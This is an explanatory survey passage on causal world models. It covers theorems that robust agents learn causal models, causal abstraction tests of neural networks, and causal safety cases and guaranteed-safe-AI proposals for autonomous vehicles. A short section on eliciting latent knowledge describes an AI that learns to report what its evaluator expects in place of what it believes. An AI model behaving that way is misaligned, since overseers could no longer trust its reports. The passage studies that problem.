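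A local intervention changes one variable as a function of its own value alone. Setting a dose to 3 and adding 3 to it are both local. Setting the dose according to the patient's age is not local, because it adds an arrow from age to dose, which could create a loop in a graph that is still unknown. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with stated probabilities, such as forcing a variable to 0 30% of the time and leaving it unchanged otherwise.

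The theorem has two main conditions. First, the decision must not change any environment variable that influences the utility. Predicting the weather meets this condition, but driving a car does not. Second, no single decision rule may be best in every version of the environment, because an agent could follow such a rule without knowing anything about the environment.

For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility. These include variables the agent never observes. The exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn at random. One exception is a task where only the average of some variable matters and a second variable affects only its spread, so the optimal decision never depends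 on the second variable.

The approximate version allows the agent a regret of up to δ under every such change. When δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret.

This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent's choices under interventions supply information that observational records lack.

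### Reading a probability from a changed guess

Suppose an agent guesses whether a parcel will arrive on time and earns one point for a correct guess. Let X be 1 if the parcel is on time, which happens with probability 0.8. The agent should guess 1. Now someone tells the agent that with probability q a clerk will hold the parcel back, forcing X to 0. The chance of an on-time arrival falls to 0.8(1 − q), and the best guess flips when this reaches one half:

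0.8(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.375.

An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can raise q until the agent changes its guess, at q = 0.375, then calculate 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

An imperfect agent may flip too early or too late. The worse guess scores |1.6(1 − q) − 1| fewer points on average than the better one, so an agent with a regret of at most 0.1 could flip anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44. The observer's estimate would then fall between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the maximum regret to 0.05 roughly halves the error, with estimates between 0.76 and 0.84.

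The same procedure recovers the arrows of the graph. Let S be 1 when the depot has all its staff. When the observer sets S to 1 and repeats the procedure, the agent flips at q = 0.444, so parcels arrive on time with probability 0.9. When the observer sets S to 0, the agent flips at q = 0.167, so the probability is 0.6. Staffing therefore affects delivery, and the graph needs an arrow S → X. In a larger system, the observer would hold every other variable fixed, so that a difference could come only from a direct arrow.

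The observer can even learn how often the depot has all its staff, although the agent never guesses that and may never see it. With staffing left alone, the agent flips at 0.375, so

0.9 · P(S = 1) + 0.6 · P(S = 0) = 0.8,

and P(S = 1) is two thirds. This assumes that staffing and delivery have no common cause missing from the list of variables, as the theorem does too. The observer can then move on to whatever influences staffing. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition: an agent that keeps control of its utility under every disturbance has to account for the causes of that utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on up the graph.

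Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables joined by one arrow. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

The simulations used a program in place of a trained agent. It computed the best decision in each case and chose at random whenever the worse decision fell within the regret limit. The simulations therefore show that the recovery procedure tolerates errors of that kind, but not whether real agents are competent enough for the procedure to work on them.

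### Four limits on the conclusion

The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor must assess these patients well without practising on them first. Probably no current system does this for all the mixtures of changes the theorem requires, and nobody could test them all. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

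The observer also needs to know the variables and the agent's goal in advance. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that the theorem treats the utility function as given and fixed, whereas a trained agent may have learned a different goal that shows only in new conditions. Suppose the parcel agent learned to treat a broken promise as 1.5 times as bad as a needless warning. It will guess "on time" only when the probability is above 0.6, and will flip at q = 0.25. An observer who assumes both mistakes count equally will calculate 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 instead of 0.8.

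The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a readable model. The parcel agent might store only the rule "guess 'on time' if q is below 0.375". That rule implies the 0.8, but it has no variable for deliveries and no arrow from staffing.

The theorem doesn't restrict how the agent arrives at its policies either. If the agent relearned its task by trial and error after every change, an observer could still reconstruct the causal model from the resulting policies, even though the agent knew none of it beforehand. The conclusion that the agent has learned a causal model is much more convincing if the agent is told only what has changed and can't practise.

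Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract interpretable causal models from capable controllers of systems that nobody yet understands, such as plasmas in fusion reactors. The extracted graph would be readable because the observer chose its variables and knew how to change them, but for a poorly understood system, finding those variables may be most of the work.

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes most robots, but it now looks removable. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment. An earlier paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which takes up space in a lane and so affects how other drivers behave. Ceriscioli and Mohan's result still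 relies on optimal policies under many different distribution shifts.

### Agents that pursue many goals

A robot may have to carry out many different instructions without ever facing a changed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for this case. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change over time. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the spanner", and the theorem also uses choices between two such sequences.

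Suppose a door opens on 80% of pushes. An observer asks the robot to push it ten times, but first to commit to a goal by moving left or right. The goal is for the door to open at most k times if the robot moves left, and more than k times if it moves right. A competent robot will move right for every k up to 7 and left from 8 onwards. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens on roughly eight pushes in ten, and so learns a transition probability without watching the door.

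For an agent that can handle n sub-goals in a row and whose success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. If the agent succeeds at only half the best possible rate, the limit rises to just 0.08, so an agent that handles long sequences of goals reveals a lot even if it often fails. The guarantee is poor for rare events. For a door that opens on 1% of pushes, the limit with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the robot might not have learned that the door opens at all.

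Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every goal about the next state, but its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

One experiment tested the recovery procedure on agents that learned from random experience in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n. The result is encouraging, but the environment was small and fully visible, whereas a real setting such as a kitchen has far more states, and an agent can't see all of them.

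The recovered model leaves out some causal facts. For example, pressing a button might usually turn on a lamp and a fan in the same time step. The transition probabilities could be identical whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the fan's circuit powers the lamp. A robot that only presses the button can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true, but if somebody unplugs the lamp, the robot needs that knowledge. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

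Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls results of this kind selection theorems, because good performance selects for certain internal structure. Nayebi's versions limit average regret over a family of test goals instead of worst-case regret, and they allow agents that choose partly at random. The key step converts regret into a rate of wrong choices. If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse one in a tenth of cases succeeds 70% of the time, a relative loss of 6.7%. A low average loss therefore means the agent rarely makes the wrong choice when the options' success rates are far apart.

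Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Low regret then doesn't reveal the underlying transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can look the same to the agent. But an agent with low regret must still distinguish, in its memory, histories that call for clearly different predictions in the tests. Its memory may lack distinctions that none of the goals test.

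None of this extends to counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action does generally leaves counterfactuals undetermined, as in the example of the two treatments with equal recovery rates.

### Why not ask the agent?

Training an agent to answer questions about its beliefs would be simpler than extracting a causal model from it, but Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honest answers. They give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the agent may have learned to predict what the engineer would say rather than to report what it believes. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

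The proof assumes that the training procedure does not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well, and that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. The first assumption might not hold if the procedure also used the agent's internal workings, but the procedure would then need some way to connect those workings to beliefs.

### Causal abstraction

A neural network is trivially a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, each a known function of earlier ones, and an engineer can set any of them. But it has far too many variables for a person to follow, and none is labeled with what it represents. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a small, readable causal model describes what the network does.

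*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the readable model, plus a block for the remaining variables. A function translates each block's activations into a value of its readable variable. The readable model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a block and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the readable model.

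*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard study of this kind. A small three-layer network receives a left pair and a right pair of items, where each item is a list of four numbers. It must output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The trained network is right more than 99% of the time. The hypothesis is that it first computes whether the left pair matches (L), then whether the right pair matches (R), and finally compares L with R.

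The test swaps activations between two runs.

1. Run the network on a base input where both pairs match. It answers yes.
2. Run it on a source input where the left pair doesn't match.
3. Copy the part of the hidden layer that supposedly stores L from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish.
4. Compare the answers. In the readable model, L is now false and R is still true, so the network should answer no.

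The share of such swaps in which the network agrees with the readable model is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, just as the combined brightness of two lamps is spread over the red and green readings. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the hidden layer that puts L into a few coordinates. With rotations, the accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that L and R are no longer stored separately there.

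### When the mapping does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation. When Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear mapping instead, the drop in the third layer vanished and accuracy was near perfect in every layer. Accuracy also exceeded 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They prove that this problem is general. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that each input produces different activations in every layer, and that every layer can still lead to any output, along with some milder technical conditions. An unrestricted mapping can then align the network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The mapping can recover both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set activations that make the network give that answer. The match is then no evidence about how the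 network solves the task, because the mapping itself computed the answer.

Sutter and colleagues found the same result in language models. They tested Pythia models of several sizes on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after an opening that mentions Juana and Kristi. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a nonlinear mapping could still align them with an algorithm for it. Such a mapping could also perfectly align untrained models of every size with the algorithm.

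In practice, the problem is narrower than the theorem implies. On the pairs task, even the nonlinear mapping scored only about 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too small. The mapping's accuracy was also low when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit it. A mapping that has captured how the network works should carry over to new names, so testing on new material is a sensible defence, but only a partial one, because the mappings did generalise to new inputs of the familiar kind.

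Another defence is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's ability did, while a sufficiently flexible mapping was near perfect from the start. They find this suggestive but admit that they cannot turn it into an argument for linearity.

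Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. A separate direction in the hidden layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

For example, suppose the unused neuron is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A rotated mapping can define a feature as the sum of these two values and leave their difference (neuron minus verb direction) fixed. For "The man next to the counter", the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For "The woman next to the counter", the sum is 2. Copying that sum into the first sentence while keeping its difference at −2 changes the neuron to 0 and the verb direction to 2, so the model continues with "are".

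The model does not use gender to choose the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does, because the mapping has connected a direction that records gender to a direction that controls verbs. The researchers found such parasite features in pretrained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a class of linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

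In the example with numbers, a check would expose the trick, because no real sentence produces a gender reading of 0. A parasite feature in a real model may be harder to spot. High accuracy on swaps is therefore not enough for an engineer who wants to rely on a readable model of a network. The engineer also needs other evidence, such as simple mappings, new test material and a comparison with untrained networks.

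### If the person had been smiling

An image classifier poses a related problem even if we completely understand its internal workings. Suppose a network labels a portrait of an unsmiling person "under 40". Would the label have been "over 40" if the person had been smiling?

Anyone can run the network on a new picture, but they first have to decide what the same person would look like with a smile. Suppose the network relies only on wrinkles around the eyes. Half the people in its photographs are smiling, and wrinkles show on 80% of the smiling faces and 20% of the others. Smiling might crease the skin. Or it might have no effect on wrinkles, and older people might both smile more for the camera and have more wrinkles. Both explanations can produce exactly the same photographs.

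| | Smiling creases the skin | Age explains both |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling people labelled "over 40" | 80% | 80% |
| People labelled "over 40" if everyone smiled | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that an unsmiling person labelled "under 40" would be "over 40" with a smile | 75–100% | 0% |

The network is the same function in both columns, so we can't tell from its accuracy or weights which column is right. A predictor that maps images directly to labels therefore can't guarantee a consistent answer to the what-if question. The answer also depends on how faces work. Even in the first column, the answer is a range, because the percentages don't determine whose skin would crease.

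Making the network use named features doesn't show how those features affect each other. If it first outputs "smile: no, wrinkles: no" and then computes the label from those two entries, a person can change the first entry to "yes" but still has to decide whether to change the second.

The designer could get a definite answer by restricting the network to features that a smile can't affect, such as hair colour. The label would then stay the same under either explanation. But the network would lose wrinkles, a useful clue to age, and the designer would be relying on causal knowledge about smiles and hair. To keep the wrinkles, the designer would have to supply a graph and a mechanism for them, as the brain-scan models do for the ventricles.

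Swapping activations inside the network doesn't settle the question either. If an engineer finds where the network records a smile and switches that record on, the result shows how the network responds to the altered record, but not necessarily how it would respond to a real smile, which might also have changed the wrinkles.

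## Safety cases for autonomous systems: causal models that people can inspect

Anyone who wants to put a driverless car on the road has to argue that it will be safe in conditions nobody has tried. Engineers make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Much of the argument is causal. For example, it may depend on how much fog shortens the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian. Engineers can't answer such a question by studying the car's neural network alone, because the answer also depends on how the world works.

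Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why accurate prediction is not enough to assess safety. A predictor may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility or a degraded sensor would change the risk. If test cars always slowed down in fog, their logs might show no more collisions in fog than in clear weather. A predictor trained on those logs would then underestimate the risk for a car that does not slow down.

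### What York's models contain

Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose writing this knowledge down in a form that both people and software can check. They and their co-authors call the result a Structural Causal World Model (SCWM). It combines five kinds of information, illustrated here for a car:

- operating conditions, such as fog, lighting and the state of the road;
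- the state of the system, such as its speed and how well its sensors are working;
- constraints, such as a rule that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see;
- uncertainty, expressed as probabilities;
- causal links, such as an arrow from fog to detection distance.

The main addition to an ordinary SCM's variables, arrows and probabilities is a set of constraints that define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. An engineer can follow the arrows backwards from a broken constraint to find possible causes, or forwards from a change in the weather to see which constraints it might break.

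Zou and colleagues intend the method for any safety-critical field, but illustrate it with examples from autonomous driving, in which they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. They did not test it on a deployed vehicle. Other uses are still only planned. AcademicJobs' *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications*, an advertisement for a PhD place at York with a June 2026 deadline, lists generating test cases and runtime monitors from SCWMs as work for the student. Howard and Kunze (2025), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, note that causal models in general have had limited use in autonomous vehicles, despite their transparency.

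### From a hazard to a number

A related paper, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), shows in more detail how engineers can trace a hazard. Its example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The safety requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian.

1. Name a hazard, such as a possible collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object.
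2. List the events that lead to it and follow from it, such as the detector missing the pedestrian or the brakes acting too late.
3. Arrange the events in a fault tree, which shows whether each one needs all of its causes (AND) or just one of them (OR).
4. List the conditions that affect each basic event. Rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun affect detection, while a wet or snowy surface affects braking.
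5. Give each condition measurable ranges. Heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest category of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

They turn the result into a Bayesian network. As the car drives, it enters the current conditions into the network, which estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

A fault tree can be badly wrong if it leaves out a cause that two events share. Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses 20% of pedestrians in heavy fog and none otherwise. If heavy fog is present 5% of the time, each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. But in fog they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, so the true rate is 0.05 × 0.04, or once in 500. A causal model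 corrects the mistake by including an arrow from fog to each sensor.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refined their ranges by fitting decision trees to simulated runs. The resulting rules are short enough to check by hand, and two of the published ones conflict. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule classifies speeds above 43.79 km/h as outside the safe range, while the other classifies speeds above 56.64 km/h as inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. The two rules therefore give opposite results for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain.

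### Passing a requirement down

A regulator may care only that the car doesn't hit anyone, but the team building the camera needs a requirement it can design for. A causal model links that safety goal to the camera requirement. The figures in the following example are invented.

Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before it starts braking and b the rate at which the brakes slow it. The car travels vt during the delay and v²/2b while braking, so it needs to detect a pedestrian from at least

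vt + v²/2b

metres away. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a car that slows by 7 m/s² on a dry floor needs 4.2 + 5.0, or about 9.1 metres after rounding. On a wet floor, where it slows by only 4 m/s², it needs 12.8 metres.

The requirement not to hit pedestrians is now three smaller ones. The camera must detect people 12.8 metres away on a wet day, the software must react within half a second, and the brakes must slow the car at 4 m/s² on a wet floor. If the software team can only get the reaction time down to 0.7 seconds, the camera team has to extend the detection distance by 1.7 metres. If darkness cuts the detection distance to 10 metres, the car can still meet the requirement on a wet floor by staying below about 25 km/h.

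If a tyre engineer objects that worn tyres won't achieve 4 m/s² on wet concrete, the team can change that number and recalculate the other requirements.

### Proofs about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay safe. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two supporters of the idea, *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, introduces its three parts. A world model predicts quantitatively how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks that, according to the world model, the proposed actions lead to acceptable outcomes.

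Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, which need not be SCMs, by how much assurance they offer. They place black-box simulators near the bottom of their scale and probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited well above them. An SCWM looks like a reasonable starting point for that higher level because its constraints and causal links are explicit.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA wants to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system designed to assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It aims to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's original plan had three parts: a shared language for models and proofs, machine learning to help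 experts build the models, and real-world applications.

The University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine UK teams would develop methods for sectors such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. The University of York has a £460,000 grant to study how frontier AI models could be used safely in a complete automated driving system, and it says the work takes place in simulated environments. A guarantee for a simulated car would be useful progress, but it would not show whether the simulation represents real roads well enough.

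### What the proof leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers only what the model includes. Suppose someone has spilled oil in the car park, and the model has no variable for oil. The brakes slow the car at only 2 m/s², so it needs 21.5 metres to stop instead of 12.8. The proof would still be valid mathematics, but the car would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 15 metres ahead.

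*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model has no way to represent. For example, if a braking model does not represent oil, a more precise estimate of braking on wet concrete will not reveal the danger of oil.

Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that a world model needs to cover only what matters for the specification and can use cautious ranges where knowledge is poor. For example, if the model allowed for any braking deceleration between 2 and 7 m/s², the proof would cover the oil even though nobody had thought of it. However, with a detection distance of 12.8 metres, the car would have to stay below about 22 km/h everywhere.

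The other part of the reply is to check the model while the system runs and switch to a safe mode if observations contradict it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* similarly proposes that when current evidence doesn't support the assumptions behind a safety claim, the system should gather more information, revise the model, defer to someone else or decline to act. York's planned monitors would also check for mismatches between predicted and actual behaviour, which engineers would use to find gaps in the SCWM.

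This is a good answer when a problem appears early and the system can stop safely. A parking car that brakes gently and slows less than expected can pull over before it encounters anyone. The answer is weaker if the first sign of the oil is a failed emergency stop, or if the system, like an aircraft or a ventilator, can't simply switch itself off.

### When does an action count as an intervention?

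A monitor that compares predictions with observations can also show that a causal model is wrong, but only if engineers know which prediction applies to what they did. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that this is not always straightforward, because a model predicts what happens under do(X = x) but doesn't specify which real actions count as do(X = x).

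One of their examples, adapted here to a test track, has two yes-or-no variables: whether the road is wet and whether the car's camera gives a low-visibility warning. Half of the test runs take place on a wet road. The warning appears in 60% of those runs and 40% of the dry ones. The team's model has an arrow from wet road to warning.

To test the model, the team sprays water on the lens before every run, so that the warning always appears. According to the model, forcing the warning on does not affect the road, so the road should still be wet in 50% of runs. It is wet in 60% of runs, because some of the spray lands on the road.

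One engineer concludes that the model is wrong. If the arrow ran from warning to wet road, the model would have predicted 60%, the share of runs with a warning in which the road was wet. Another engineer defends the original model by pointing out that the spray changed two variables at once, so it did not test do(warning = on).

The second engineer is right about the spray, but we know that only because we know where the water went. We couldn't tell from the measurements alone. Jørgensen and colleagues add three more actions that also change both variables, and choose the numbers so that every result is consistent with the reversed arrow.

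| Action | What happens | Prediction if wet road causes warning | Prediction if warning causes wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the warning on | Road wet in 60% of runs | 50% | 60% |
| Force the warning off | Road wet in 40% of runs | 50% | 40% |
| Make the road wet | Warning in 50% of runs | 60% | 50% |
| Make the road dry | Warning in 50% of runs | 40% | 50% |

Four clumsy actions could match the wrong model this well only by a remarkable coincidence. Some researchers have suggested that the absence of such coincidences is a basic property of causal models. But a less exact match can easily occur in practice.

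Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the obvious way to define an intervention more carefully is circular. Under this definition, an action counts as do(warning = on) if it turns the warning on, leaves every other mechanism as it was and creates no new dependence between variables. An action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. If the result doesn't match, the action doesn't count as the intervention, so no experiment can contradict a model that fits the ordinary records.

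They also prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements lead back to the same circular definition:

- if an action's results match those of an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention;
- one action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results;
- whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering;
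- an action that creates new dependences between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

To make a model testable, the team has to give up at least one of these. For example, it could count any action that forces the warning on as do(warning = on), whatever else the action does. The spray would then refute the original model, even though that model was right about the camera. If the set of possible actions is large enough, a rule this strict will reject many sensible models, because some action will always disturb two things at once.

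A more forgiving rule counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine paying people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week to see how it affects their hearts. If some of them also start exercising to compensate, their results no longer isolate the effect of smoking. Buying a lighter is part of taking up smoking, but a new exercise routine is not. Under this rule, it is difficult to agree on which actions are simple.

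Broad variables cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, a model uses total cholesterol to predict a heart-disease score. One extra unit of "bad" cholesterol raises the true score by 2, and one extra unit of "good" cholesterol lowers it by 1. A model fitted to the ordinary records predicts that one extra unit of total cholesterol raises the score by 0.5, which is wrong for both types. "Visibility" in a driving model could have the same fault, because fog, darkness and a dirty lens may affect the camera in different ways.

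The proofs concern causal Bayesian networks, but Jørgensen and colleagues think the same considerations apply to SCMs. For example, the school's homework experiment could distinguish between models only if ordering students to do more homework counts as do(H = 2).

To avoid explaining away every failure, a team preparing a safety case should decide before the test which actions count as setting a variable. It might agree that closing the blinds until a light meter reads 20 lux counts as setting the illumination to 20 lux, and that nothing else in the garage should change. If the model predicts that the camera will then detect people at 12 metres, but it detects them only at 8, the model is wrong. The team may later discover that the blinds cast confusing shadows and add a variable for them, but it should then test the new model on new runs.

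### How many tests it takes

Even when everyone agrees on the actions, rare events are hard to test. Suppose the specification allows one collision for every million times a hidden pedestrian steps out. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a team needs about three million such encounters without a collision.

A model made of parts can reduce the amount of testing needed. If a collision requires both the main detector and a backup system to fail, the team can test them separately. To support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand encounters for each system, it needs about 3,000 encounters per system without a failure. But multiplying the two rates to get one in a million assumes that the systems fail independently, and fog could make that assumption as wrong as it was for the camera and the laser scanner. The team should therefore also test both systems together in the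 conditions most likely to make both fail.

### Do people understand a system better when they see its causes?

An inspectable model is of little use if people learn nothing from inspecting it. Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller and colleagues (2020) got encouraging results in an early experiment, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They showed 120 people recordings of AI agents playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight.

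The researchers drew a causal graph of the game by hand, and software learned the equations from the agents' play. The program used this model to answer questions about why an agent had taken one action instead of another. It might explain that the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because more depots would help it destroy more enemy units. Participants then predicted what an agent would do next. Those given explanations from the causal model predicted better and were more satisfied than those given two other kinds of explanation.

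The participants read sentences generated from the causal model and did not inspect the model itself. The agents had learned to play by trial and reward, and didn't use the model to choose their actions. The experiment is therefore evidence that causal explanations can help people anticipate an agent, but it doesn't test whether people can find mistakes in a causal model.

Later results are more mixed. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Some saw causal explanations ("because you did this") and others saw counterfactual ones ("if you had done that instead"). People predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but no more accurately than with causal ones. Even so, they found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

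Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) found a similar gap in four experiments with 731 people. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but did not predict the AI's decisions any better with them. The counterfactual explanations improved the decisions people made for themselves, however. A safety team that only asks reviewers whether an explanation was helpful could therefore be misled.

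*How causal information affects decisions* (Min Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested something closer to an SCM by giving people causal information, including diagrams, before they made a choice. The information helped people reason about unfamiliar, made-up situations. But in everyday matters such as health, it could make their decisions worse, apparently because it interfered with what they already knew.

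That result should worry anyone who plans to show causal diagrams to experienced engineers, although most of the participants were members of the public making everyday choices. A better test for safety cases would give one group of reviewers an SCWM with a few deliberate mistakes, such as a missing arrow from fog to the laser scanner, and give another group the same information as text. Researchers could then count how many mistakes each group found and how often it objected to something correct.
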